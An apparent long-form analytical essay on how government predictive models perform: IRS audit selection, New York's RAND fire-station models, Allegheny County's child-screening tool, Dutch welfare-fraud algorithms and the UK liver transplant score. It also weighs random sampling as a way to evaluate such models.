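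Even so, looking for anomalies may give the first sign of a new scheme, whereas a model trained on past audits can detect only the kinds of error that examiners have already found. Barry Johnson, a former chief data and analytics officer at the IRS, told Sahadi that AI would make the agency more efficient at finding noncompliance.

### Why the IRS set past results aside

The explanations IRS officials gave TIGTA were mostly about change over time. Officials responsible for large partnerships said they wanted a more forward-looking method because these taxpayers constantly change their behaviour. The corporate division retrains its model on each year's returns to limit drift, a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and what it is meant to predict.

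Audit results also arrive late. For tax year 2021, the first examinations of individual returns could begin in October 2022, and the IRS last ran the classification model in February 2023. Only an examination that opened and closed within those months could have influenced the model. Corporate examinations that closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average.

These are good reasons not to wait for the current year's results, but the IRS could still use results from earlier years. TIGTA suggested that it could check whether the issues the classification model recommends lead to adjustments, and stop recommending those that consistently do not. The IRS could also look for productive issues that examiners had added themselves and train the model to find them, and investigate where examiners' decisions differ from the model's recommendations.

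These uses have some of the selection problems described earlier. For example, an examiner might add an issue because of something in the taxpayer's books that is not on the return, so a model that recommends the issue for every similar return will probably do worse than the examiner. IRS managers also told TIGTA that examinations ending without any change tend to close sooner, so examinations that close quickly would give a skewed picture.

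Past results are still useful for checking a model. If returns with the highest anomaly scores rarely lead to adjustments, the score is a poor guide to noncompliance among the returns it selects, though it may perform differently on others. TIGTA found that the IRS lacked adequate processes for showing whether its deployed models did better than the methods they replaced.

The IRS had tested the models with varying rigour before deploying them. It compared the classification model with human screeners in a controlled pilot. It tested the corporate model on past audits but ran no randomised trial, and it deployed the partnership model without a pilot. Four years after the corporate model came into use, the corporate division had no specific data on the results of examinations that the model had helped to select. Managers estimated that the classification model would yield a gain of $26.1 million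 a year in assessed tax. The estimated gain came from moving 14 screeners to examination work, so it measures the value of their time and not the quality of the model's suggestions.

The IRS agreed to use examination results to monitor and refine its models, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. In September 2026 TIGTA reported on five AI systems that help the IRS choose its work. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, staff said they had checked data quality, but only one of the five systems had documents describing the tests. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* adds that two had no documented impact assessment.

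### More tax per hour, and more audits without a change

The return selection model for individuals would have helped choose which returns to examine, while the classification model only suggests what to examine on returns that DIF has already ranked. TIGTA reports that, based on a pilot, the selection model was expected to produce more assessed tax per hour of examination, but also a higher no-change rate. IRS managers had therefore not decided whether to deploy it.

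The result agrees with the trade-off in the tax simulations, and comes from a test that IRS managers say used random sampling and controls. One likely reason for the result is that the selection model adds up risk across the whole return. This may favour large discrepancies, some of which have innocent explanations.

Assessed tax per hour can also understate the burden on compliant taxpayers if examinations that find no error are shorter than those that do. Four 5-hour examinations that found nothing would lower the hourly figure no more than one such examination lasting 20 hours, but they would trouble four people instead of one. TIGTA's report gives no figures for either measure, so outsiders cannot calculate how much extra tax the model yielded for each additional compliant person it selected.

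The decision was awkward because the IRS commissioner had told Congress in February 2024 that AI could reduce no-change audits. The model also had to comply with a Treasury directive not to raise audit rates above historical levels for households with incomes below $400,000. IRS researchers acknowledged that they would have to resolve this before deployment, since the directive would affect which returns the model could select.

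TIGTA's advice contains some of the same tension. It treats the no-change rate as a key measure of whether the IRS selects returns well, but it also suggests adding an algorithm that accounts for how much extra tax an examination might produce. The pilot and the simulations suggest that this addition could raise the no-change rate.

### Large partnerships: 33 of 36 examinations without a change

A partnership usually pays no income tax. Its partners, which may be people, companies or other partnerships, report their shares of its profits and losses on their own returns. Some structures have many layers of partnerships, which makes it hard for an examiner to trace a transaction to the person who owes the tax.

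TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) describes how the IRS used its new program for large partnerships. The model analysed 282,884 returns for tax year 2021, all from partnerships with assets above $10 million, and identified 1,617 of the largest. The IRS then chose 150 from a range of industries, selected 78 for examination, and added four more because of related transactions, for a total of 82. These partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion. The IRS ran the model only once, which excluded 2,204 returns filed after February 2023.

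By 31 December 2025, about two years after selection, the IRS had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them (92 per cent) without a change. Another 43 examinations were in progress, and three cases had no examiner. TIGTA does not disclose how many of the other three closed cases ended in adjustments and how many the IRS never examined. If the IRS never examined one or two of them, the no-change rate among completed examinations was 94 or 97 per cent.

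The new program's early no-change rate is 45 percentage points higher than the 47 per cent TIGTA gives for all partnership returns for tax year 2021, but that group includes far smaller businesses. GAO provides a closer comparison. It found that almost 81 per cent of audits of partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners ended without a change for tax years 2010 to 2018. The new program's early rate is 11 percentage points higher than that.

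Chance could explain much of that smaller gap. If each closed case had an 81 per cent chance of ending without a change, at least 33 of 36 would end that way about 7 per cent of the time. With a 47 per cent chance, that would happen less than once in a million times.

The timing of closures is a more serious reason for caution. An examiner who finds nothing can stop, while one who finds a problem has to establish its size and may have to argue about it with the partnership's advisers. As an extreme example, if half of all examinations ended without a change after two years and the other half led to adjustments after four, the no-change rate among closed examinations would be 100 per cent after three years.

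GAO's data may contain a real case of this. The no-change rate it reported for audits of large partnerships rose from 75 per cent for tax year 2017 to 96 per cent for 2018. But the IRS had closed only 28 of the 58 audits for 2018, and 96 per cent would match 27 no-change results out of those 28.

The new program's final no-change rate could still fall anywhere from 40 per cent of the original 82 cases, if all 46 unfinished cases led to adjustments, to 96 per cent, if none did. The rate would finish near 47 per cent if the IRS closed about six of the 46 without a change, and near the older figure of 81 per cent if it closed about 33 that way.

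A program can also have a high no-change rate and still pay for itself. If 100 examinations cost $20 million and only eight lead to adjustments, the program breaks even when those eight bring in an average of $2.5 million each. TIGTA cites research, in which the IRS took part, that put the average adjustment in complex partnership cases at eight times that in large corporate cases, with $20 of revenue for every dollar spent.

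GAO's figures are much less encouraging. Audits that changed a large partnership's return between tax years 2010 and 2018 reduced its reported income by $264,000 on average. The two findings may not conflict, because they cover different groups and a partnership's income differs from the tax its partners owe. An adjustment can raise one partner's tax and lower another's. But together the findings leave it uncertain whether a few large finds will make up for the audits that found nothing.

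The 92 per cent also reflects factors other than the model. The final list depended partly on the size of the partnerships, the IRS's wish to cover several industries and its specialists' judgement. An audit of a well-chosen return can still end without a change if the examiner runs out of time or cannot follow the partnership's structure. GAO suggests that a high no-change rate could mean the IRS lacks the skill to find noncompliance. The unit that examines partnerships lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 employees during 2025, which could make that problem worse.

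### Models checked against specialists' opinions

Before the first results came in, GAO had warned that the IRS had little basis for saying what its partnership scores measured. To develop both the 2018 model and the newer one, the IRS had asked specialists whether they agreed with the models' choice of returns to flag, rather than using a representative sample of returns. For the 2018 model, it had drawn random samples, but only from returns above a minimum level of predicted risk.

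Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 partnership returns and specialists agree that 80 look risky. This suggests that the model can reproduce the specialists' judgement, but nobody has found out how many of those 80 partnerships broke the rules, or how many of the other 900 did. The test is also partly circular, because specialists helped choose the newer model's risk factors and weights. GAO acknowledged their considerable expertise but found that the IRS had not tested those choices against audits that had uncovered noncompliance.

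Officials said that randomly sampling all the partnerships their division oversaw would have cost too much. After GAO's criticism, specialists reviewed 51 randomly chosen returns that the newer model had rated as having no risk, along with 170 that it had flagged. GAO accepted that this met its recommendation on sampling. The review was an improvement, but specialists reading a return may miss what a full audit would find. Even if all 51 partnerships were compliant, up to about 6 per cent of the "no risk" group could still be breaking the rules, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

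GAO's recommendation to test the models' assumptions against audit outcomes remained open in early 2026. The IRS was piloting a way to improve the models with audit data, and officials said in February that they aimed to update the models by 30 September.

### Fewer audits leave less to learn from

If the IRS trains a partnership model on past audits, the model inherits the old selection rule and the gaps in those audits, which include kinds of partnership that the IRS rarely examined and schemes that its examiners failed to recognise. An unsupervised model does not use audit results, so the IRS cannot tell whether a high score means noncompliance or just an unusual business.

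The IRS is also producing fewer audit results. According to TIGTA, the examination rate for partnerships with at least $10 million in assets fell from 2.7 per cent for tax year 2011 to less than 0.1 per cent for 2023. Even though the number of returns more than doubled, these rates imply that examinations fell from about 3,800 to fewer than 340. The IRS may still open more for 2023.

IRS officials expect the 2025 staff cuts to reduce the number of audits further. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they said the agency may then have too few audit outcomes to train new models reliably, or to retrain existing ones when a new tax law changes how people behave. One official said the IRS might not deploy a model for prioritising returns because the agency might no longer have the staff to audit them.

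The IRS audited few large partnerships even before the cuts. GAO counted 54 such audits for tax year 2019. The IRS would need about 240 completed audits under the old method and another 240 under a new model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the no-change rate from 81 to 70 per cent.

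## Case reports: fire stations, child protection, welfare fraud and liver transplants

Few agencies could run even a comparison of that size. A city does not choose at random which fire stations to close, and a transplant service would struggle to justify ignoring its own ranking for hundreds of patients. Outsiders mostly learn how such systems perform from case reports, which are accounts of a single system by journalists, campaigners, patients or the people who built it.

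### New York's fire stations

In 1968 the New York City Fire Department began a joint project with the New York City-Rand Institute, an offshoot of RAND, a research organisation best known for military work. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, a 1975 account of the project, describes its purpose as improving services while demand was rising steeply. The Markup describes it as an attempt to save money by finding out which stations the city could close without losing much firefighting capacity. The project may have had both purposes, but a model that suits one may not suit the other.

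The department had previously judged its stations by deaths and property damage, which are close to the policy goal. RAND's models concentrated on response time, the time between a fire company hearing about a fire and its truck arriving. Every alarm produces a response time, whereas fatal fires are so rare that a planner would need years of data to see whether closing one station had led to more deaths. The analysts knew that response time was a proxy. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discusses using internal performance measures as proxies for global ones, and how to handle loss of life and other rare but important events.

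Response time leaves out what firefighters do after they arrive, such as working out which building is on fire, getting in and rescuing people. It also leaves out preventive work. The Markup gives the example of patrols that check whether hydrants work.

To predict travel times, analysts ran a field experiment in the city and fitted a simple physical formula. If *D* is the distance, *a* the engine's acceleration and *v* its cruising speed, the average travel time is

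*T* = 2√(*D*/*a*) for short trips, and *T* = *v*/*a* + *D*/*v* for longer ones

On a short trip, a fire engine never reaches cruising speed, so a journey four times as long takes only twice the time. The experiment suggested that traffic and the hour of day made little difference to travel times. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) estimates a region's average travel time from its area, its number of fire companies, the rate of alarms and the time companies spend on each alarm. RAND said the city had based its recent changes to fire companies partly on this analysis. Segregation by Design's *The Bronx*, a polemical account, calls the project's data small and biased, and claims that the models left out the river between Harlem and the South Bronx.

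Comparing average response times can lead a planner to close the busiest stations. Suppose that closing a station adds 0.3 minutes to the average response in a crowded district with 5,000 alarms a year, and 1 minute in a spread-out district with 400. A planner who compares only these averages will close the station in the crowded district, even though that adds 1,500 minutes of delay over the year, compared with 400 for the other. RAND's analysts may not have made this particular mistake, since their regional model took the rate of alarms into account.

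*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* reports that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, the city also began sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less likely to be serious. Other accounts give larger numbers. The Markup writes that RAND's system wrongly indicated that the city could close 34 of its busiest stations, many of them in the South Bronx, without significantly worse results. Segregation by Design mentions a recommendation to close 13 companies across the Bronx. The accounts may cover different years, or some may count recommendations and others closures.

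The Markup reports that officials often skipped one of the models' recommended closures if the residents had political influence, and made further cuts in areas that had already lost stations.

The South Bronx then had a decade of fires and abandonment. Forty-four census tracts lost more than half of their housing, and by 1977 a quarter of a million people had left or been driven out. The Markup, drawing on Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, calls the algorithm the crucial factor. It notes that the fire department attributed less than 7 per cent of the fires to arson, which undermines the popular explanation that landlords or tenants burned the buildings down. But a low arson rate does not show that the station closures caused the losses. Demand on the department was already climbing before 1972, and owners were abandoning buildings for other reasons. A stronger test would compare districts that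 lost a station with equally poor districts that kept theirs.

Firefighters' unions sued the city, claiming that the cuts were racially motivated. The city relied on RAND's figures, and the courts dismissed the case. The case was about the city's motives, so it did not settle whether a station with a good response time was also good at putting out fires.

### Child protection in Allegheny County

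When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from the county's records on the family. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them. The policy goal is to find the children who will come to serious harm if the county does nothing.

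The county had no direct record of that harm, so the developers, led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan and the social-work researcher Emily Putnam-Hornstein, trained two models on past calls. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years if it did investigate.

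A second version, introduced in late 2018, dropped the repeat-report model and kept the removal model. This got rid of the label that reflected people's greater readiness to report poor families, and removal is a more serious event than another report. But caseworkers seek removal and a judge approves it, so the model is trained on which families the authorities have separated in the past. If two children are in equal danger but one has a grandmother nearby who takes her in, the county may remove only the other, and the records will then show different outcomes for the same danger.

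Guerdan and colleagues distinguish outcomes that depend on the agency's decision from those that do not. A child's removal depends on two decisions by the county, which normally has to investigate before it finds grounds for removal and then has to decide whether to act on them. If a high score leads to an investigation that would not otherwise have happened, the score makes removal more likely. If the child is then removed, the removal would count as a correct prediction when a later model is trained on that case.

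The most detailed civil-liberties critique is *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and HRDAG. It argues that the developers presented policy decisions as technical ones. It also criticises the use of data from the county jail and mental-health services, because parents cannot erase past contact with these institutions, however much their lives have changed. Such records are also more complete for people who rely on public services than for people who pay for private care.

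They also examine the tool's rule for combining scores, which gives a household the score of its highest-scoring child. If each child had an independent 5 per cent chance of scoring in the top band, a family with four children would have about a 19 per cent chance of a top-band score. Siblings share most of their records, so the true difference between large and small families would be smaller, but the rule can still raise the scores of large families.

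The developers answered the charge that they were only predicting the county's own behaviour by comparing the scores of children in past calls with injuries treated at a Pittsburgh children's hospital (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020, *JAMA Pediatrics*). Children rated high-risk had markedly more injuries than those rated low-risk. Since doctors record injuries and the model was not trained on them, this is good evidence that the score contains some information about harm as well as about caseworkers' habits.

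The hospital check is weaker evidence that the score ranks families correctly. Many calls concern neglect, which may never cause an injury that needs hospital treatment. The two sets of records are also not entirely separate, because a doctor who suspects abuse has to report it, and that report can lead to removal. A high injury rate also does not show that an investigation would prevent further injuries. The critique and the hospital check are compatible, since a score can predict injuries on average and still overstate the danger in some families because of where their records come from.

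How screeners use the score also matters. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that if the tool had decided alone, the share of children sent for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The screeners' actual decisions reduced this gap to 9 points. County officials replied that the first figure described a hypothetical use of a tool designed to advise staff. The reply is fair, but it means the county relies on screeners to disagree with the score in the right cases.

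### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and can investigate only some of them. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model, originally developed by the consultancy Accenture, to rank recipients for investigation. The policy goal was to pay people what the law entitled them to. The model's objective was the probability that an investigation would find a breach of the rules, and its labels came from 12,707 past investigations.

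The city later gave journalists the model and details of its inputs. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), published by *WIRED* with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' judgements of a person's character. The journalists changed one characteristic of an invented recipient at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score.

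The label was the same for someone who hid a salary and someone who made a mistake on a form. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on forms, a model can predict this label accurately without finding more fraud. Investigators may also have checked some kinds of people more often or more thoroughly. An overpayment, unlike a child's removal, exists before anyone investigates, but the old files contain little about recipients whom investigators seldom suspected.

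Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after its own audit office warned of possible bias. The city also opened its files, which let outsiders find faults they could otherwise only have guessed at from complaints.

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to flag new welfare applications that needed a closer look. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while catching just as many errors, and to treat applicants more evenly than caseworkers did. The developers chose a type of model whose workings they could inspect, limited it to 15 inputs and left out nationality and gender. The labels again came from past investigations.

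Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) followed the project for *MIT Technology Review*, with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, they report that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, even though it did not use nationality. The developers then reweighted the training data, so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. This largely removed the difference on the old data.

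In 2023 the city tested the reweighted model for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned, but the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at identifying those who needed investigation. The city abandoned the project that November.

Part of the reversal could have been due to chance. If the pilot had contained two groups of 800 applicants and the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of each, the difference between the two observed rates would have had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points could have arisen by chance. Chance could also have affected the developers' original correction, because they had adjusted the weights to a limited set of past investigations. New applicants may also have differed from the people investigated earlier,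 and reweighting cannot make up for kinds of applicant missing from the files. The pilot gives little evidence about ineligible applicants whom nobody investigated.

A council that represents welfare recipients in Amsterdam had opposed the project throughout, partly because it thought the city should be helping people rather than looking for better ways to suspect them. Officials answered that caseworkers had biases too, and that the city could at least measure a model's biases. This was a reasonable argument for running a pilot, but not for using the model once it had failed to outperform the caseworkers.

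### The UK's score for liver transplants

A transplant service has to decide which patient gets each donated liver. The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals. Under need, the sickest patient comes first. Under utility, the liver goes to whoever will live longest after the operation. Under benefit, it goes to the person whose life the transplant will extend the most.

The UK chose to rank patients by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared the three goals with existing practice, in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised years of life across the population. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the system, gives the same two aims on its web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The scheme began on 20 March 2018. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by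 geographic zone, and each centre allocated them by estimated need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* by Allen, Taylor and colleagues.

The new scheme covers livers from brain-dead donors. Livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped still go to individual transplant centres, where doctors choose the recipient.

For each liver, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the patients who might receive it. In simplified form,

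score = ∫₀⁵ [*S*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)] d*t*

*S*₁(*t*) is the predicted probability that the patient is alive after *t* years with this liver, and *S*₀(*t*) is the same probability without a transplant. The integral is the expected time gained within five years, which the scheme measures in days. Both predictions come from models that Allen and colleagues fitted to the national transplant registry. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues count 28 inputs describing the donor and the patient in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The patient with the highest score is offered the liver first.

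#### What the five-year limit does

The designers stopped at five years because they had no data for longer periods. Narayanan and colleagues report that in 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group objected that the limit would understate how much young people stood to gain.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, cites a 2024 modelling study by Attia, Webb and colleagues that supports this. The study calculated scores using data from patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit. Older and younger patients had equally severe disease on the standard blood-test measures. The table shows median predictions.

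| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

Five years is about 1,826 days, so both groups come fairly close to the maximum after a transplant. In an invented example, the younger patient would live for 30 years with a new liver and the older one for 12. Their true gains would be about 28 and 11 years, but the score would still put the older patient first by a wide margin.

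Narayanan and colleagues also conclude that the score, though intended to measure benefit, ranks patients largely by need. About 85 per cent of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is roughly 4.5 years for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. The ranking therefore depends mainly on how soon each patient is predicted to die without a transplant.

#### How the old rules entered the data

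Because of the limit, a young patient's later decades do not count. The limit does not explain why the model also predicts that, without a transplant, older patients will die about three times sooner than younger patients with equally severe disease. Age itself makes people more vulnerable, but the waiting-list data may have exaggerated the difference.

Under the earlier rules, doctors tried to give livers to the patients in greatest need. Once a patient had a transplant, nobody could observe how long she would have lived without it. Suppose 100 young patients join the list. Without a transplant, 40 would die after six months and 60 after three years, so their average survival would be two years. If doctors notice who is deteriorating and quickly operate on 30 of the 40, the average among the 70 who remain is 2.6 years. A model that treats the 30 as similar to the others will overestimate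 how long young patients can wait.

The same could happen with older patients, so the net effect depends on whom doctors used to favour and how much of their reasoning the registry recorded. Attia and colleagues suggest that biases in the waiting-list data may limit the accuracy of the predictions, but they don't establish how large those biases are. The model of survival after a transplant has a related weakness, because its training data covered only people who had received one, and doctors may have accepted older candidates only if they were unusually fit.

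Narayanan and colleagues describe evidence that the score also predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The designers had fitted separate models to the two groups, so the contradiction was not visible in either set of weights. Researchers found it only by entering the same patient twice, with and without cancer. In the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. A reader's comment beneath the essay cites a published defence of the scheme, which argued that some patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That might justify giving those patients lower priority, but it does not justify predicting that cancer itself makes patients live longer.

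#### Results, replies and revisions

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives the scheme's results up to September 2025. Before the change, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list. Afterwards the yearly figure ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. Survival in the first year after a transplant did not change significantly. These results suggest some improvement on the waiting list, at least in some years, but the pandemic and the move from regional to national sharing make it hard to tell how much the score contributed. The results do not measure the total years of life gained, which was one of the scheme's two aims.

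Younger patients appear to wait an average of 156 days longer than those over 60, according to TechInformed, which cites a BBC report based on NHS figures. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

NHS Blood and Transplant rejected a similar claim about people under 40. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues print, it said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score over three years, and another 285 through other routes. This disproves the claim that young people could never come first, but it does not show whether 133 was a fair number, because the agency did not say how many people of that age were waiting or how ill they were.

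Statistics on all transplants would understate the score's effect on young people, because doctors have used livers allocated by individual centres to help patients whom the score disadvantages. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response by a charity for people with a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in young adults, says that these livers have been a lifeline for some of the charity's members.

The agency has revised the formula but kept the five-year limit. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the score, a change that Narayanan and colleagues describe as correcting the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer.

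A broader review followed, which produced a draft in September 2025. The charity PSC Support welcomed the draft's recommendations for a simpler score based on need that includes quality of life, and for a way for patients to appeal. The draft also recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable. The charity complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

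Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reports that the review is complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will lead its implementation. Rowe, a critic of the old score and one of Attia's co-authors, will therefore help to replace it. In July 2026, however, the agency still said on its website that it used the Transplant Benefit Score to match livers to patients.

A score based on need would have its own problem with old data. Since 2018, patients with high benefit scores have tended to receive livers first, so the registry contains fewer long waits for them than it otherwise would. Anyone using data from those years to estimate survival without a transplant will need to allow for the score's influence, just as its designers needed to allow for doctors' influence. The livers that centres allocated themselves provide some variation, but doctors may have chosen those recipients for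 unrecorded reasons.

### What case reports can establish

A good case report can show how a failure happened. Anyone with the liver formula can enter two patients who differ only in age or in having cancer and see what changes, without surveying other algorithms. A report can also establish the order of events. Patients warned about the five-year limit before the scheme began, and Amsterdam's model passed a fairness test on old data before it failed on new applicants. A single case is also enough to refute a general claim. Amsterdam's shows that leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment of migrants.

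The causes of what followed are harder to establish. A writer who knows that the South Bronx burned can trace the fires back to the fire models, and may give less attention to landlords, the city's finances or earlier housing policy. Reports also tend to compare an algorithm with an ideal, when the relevant comparison is usually with what the agency did before. Amsterdam's pilot is unusually informative because caseworkers also assessed applications, so their assessments can be compared with the algorithm's.

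Case reports cannot show how common such failures are. Journalists have good reasons to investigate systems that seem to have harmed people, and few readers are interested in a model that chose inspections slightly better than its predecessor. If 100 agencies adopt an algorithm, 10 of the systems fail, and journalists write about five of the failures and two of the successes, then 71 per cent of the published cases will be failures, although only 10 per cent of the systems failed. The same seven articles could appear if 40 systems had failed and journalists had discovered only five.

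The second possibility is realistic because failures are easiest to document where an agency cooperates. Rotterdam handed over its model, Amsterdam let reporters follow its experiment, and anyone can calculate a Transplant Benefit Score with an online tool built by a surgeon who has studied the score. An agency that keeps its formula secret and never examines the cases it rejects may have a worse system that nobody criticises. Developers' accounts are biased the other way, because a team is more likely to publish a model that its agency adopted than one the agency dropped. Adding up the published cases from both kinds of source would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems are missing from either.

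## Remedies that have been tried, and the case against optimising at all

An agency can check for itself whether its model works by choosing some cases by lottery and comparing their results with those of the cases the model chose. The agency will also learn something about people the model would have ignored.

### How many random cases, and what they cost

The number of cases an agency must check at random depends on how precise an estimate it wants, and hardly at all on how many people it oversees. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, cite a 2018 guideline in which the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, asked federal programmes to estimate their rate of improper payments to within 3 percentage points at the 95 per cent confidence level. If an agency checks *n* payments at random and a share *p*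 are improper, the margin of error is about 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is near 25 per cent, a margin of 3 points takes about 800 checks. Equally precise estimates for each of ten kinds of claimant would take about 8,000, and estimates in dollars usually need more, because a few large errors dominate the total.

Henderson and colleagues also measured how much detection an agency gives up. They treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. Each year a selection rule could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received audit results only for those returns, after a one-year delay. It also had to estimate the average underreported tax among all the returns. The researchers ran each rule 20 times on different subsets of the data.

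| How the rule chose returns | Tax found ($ million) | No-change rate | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts | 43.6 | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Same, with a random tenth; a model makes the estimate | 41.3 | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Same, with a random tenth; only that tenth makes the estimate | 41.3 | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
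| Adaptive bin sampling, higher yield | 41.5 | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, more precise | 40.5 | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| All at random | 12.7 | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing a tenth of the audits at random reduced the tax found by about 5 per cent, a loss too small to distinguish from chance in the experiment. It also led to roughly 11 more no-change audits among each year's 600, but it cut the bias of the model's population estimate from 16 to 6 per cent.

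Henderson and colleagues' method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into bins by predicted amount, gives the riskier bins more audits, and picks at random within each bin. Suppose an authority can audit 100 of 1,000 returns (the figures are invented). It might assign 10 audits to the 700 safest returns, 30 to the next 200 and 60 to the riskiest 100. One of the safest returns then has a 1 in 70 chance of an audit, so any error the examiner finds there counts 70 times in the population estimate. One of the riskiest has a 60 per cent chance, so its error counts 1.67 times. This is importance weighting, and the agency knows the probabilities because it set them.

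The resulting estimate is unbiased but imprecise. Even in the more precise version, its spread was 1.7 times that of a fully random sample, so an authority would need nearly three times as many audits for equal reliability, but each audit would find about three times as much tax. The model's estimate with a random tenth had a typical total error, combining bias and spread, of about 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent or more for bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still reject such estimates for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small. The researchers could calculate the bias only because the IRS had audited every return in the pool.

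The costs could differ in real use. The rules in the experiment selected roughly one return in twenty, while the IRS audits fewer than one in a hundred. Ranking by predicted amount also happened to select quite varied returns, and Henderson and colleagues warn that this may not happen in a larger population.

### The burden on compliant people

Random audits burden people whom nobody suspects. In the experiment, more than half of the fully random audits found less than $200 of underreported tax. The IRS's research audits are also unusually thorough, so each takes more of a compliant person's time than a letter about a single deduction would.

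Keeping the number of random audits small limits the total burden, and a lottery spreads that burden instead of sending auditors back to the same kind of filer every year. An agency could also check fewer items or pay people for their time, although a narrow check can miss the unexpected errors that random selection is meant to find.

The objection is stronger in child protection. A county that selected calls at random would investigate some families with no sign of danger and, if its staff were fully occupied, would have to leave some worrying calls uninvestigated. It could select at random only among calls near its usual threshold, but it would then learn nothing about families far below that threshold.

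### The IRS's use of AI to draw research samples

The IRS has tried to learn more from fewer research audits. GAO's *Tax Gap* reports that the annual sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015, and has been about 4,000 in most years since 2017. For tax year 2019, the IRS began using AI models to choose part of the sample. It drew 4,000 returns by each method, then dropped the old one before it had the full results.

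The new method draws two samples. The first contains 1,500 returns. Every return has some chance of selection, but the method groups returns by how likely they are to reveal kinds of noncompliance that recent samples have missed. The second contains 2,500 returns with a high chance of a large tax change. The IRS skipped the second sample for 2020 because of a pandemic backlog.

Earlier samples included more than 2,500 EITC claimants a year, and the new ones include fewer than 500. If each is treated as a simple random sample with an error rate near 25 per cent, the margin of error rises from 1.7 points to at least 3.8, which would miss OMB's 2018 standard. IRS officials acknowledged that smaller samples would make their estimates less certain. They are exploring ways to add data from ordinary audits, which would bring back the selection problems that random audits avoid.

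IRS officials told GAO that they would judge the new samples partly by the no-change rate and the average adjustment. These measures suit a program meant to catch errors, but a research sample is meant to measure how many people comply. A sample can score better on both measures by including fewer compliant people, which makes it less informative about them. The web page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) describes a later evaluation plan that also compares the predicted number of no-change audits with the actual number, which is a better test of the models. By May 2025, however, the IRS had paused work on a process for validating the models.

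Random selection also cannot reveal errors that examiners miss. The IRS estimates what its best examiners would have found by comparing examiners with one another. This adjustment raises its estimate of tax underreported by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The method generally requires each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, which is harder with a sample of 4,000. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally found different issues from those identified by the examiners who conduct the research audits.

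### Outside records and the surrogate index

An agency can also use outcomes that its own decisions do not produce, as the developers in Allegheny County did with hospital injuries. A safety regulator could match its register of firms to insurance claims for workplace injuries, which exist whether or not an inspector has visited. It would then see outcomes for firms that its model had always scored as safe, although it would need legal permission to link the files and some injured workers never claim.

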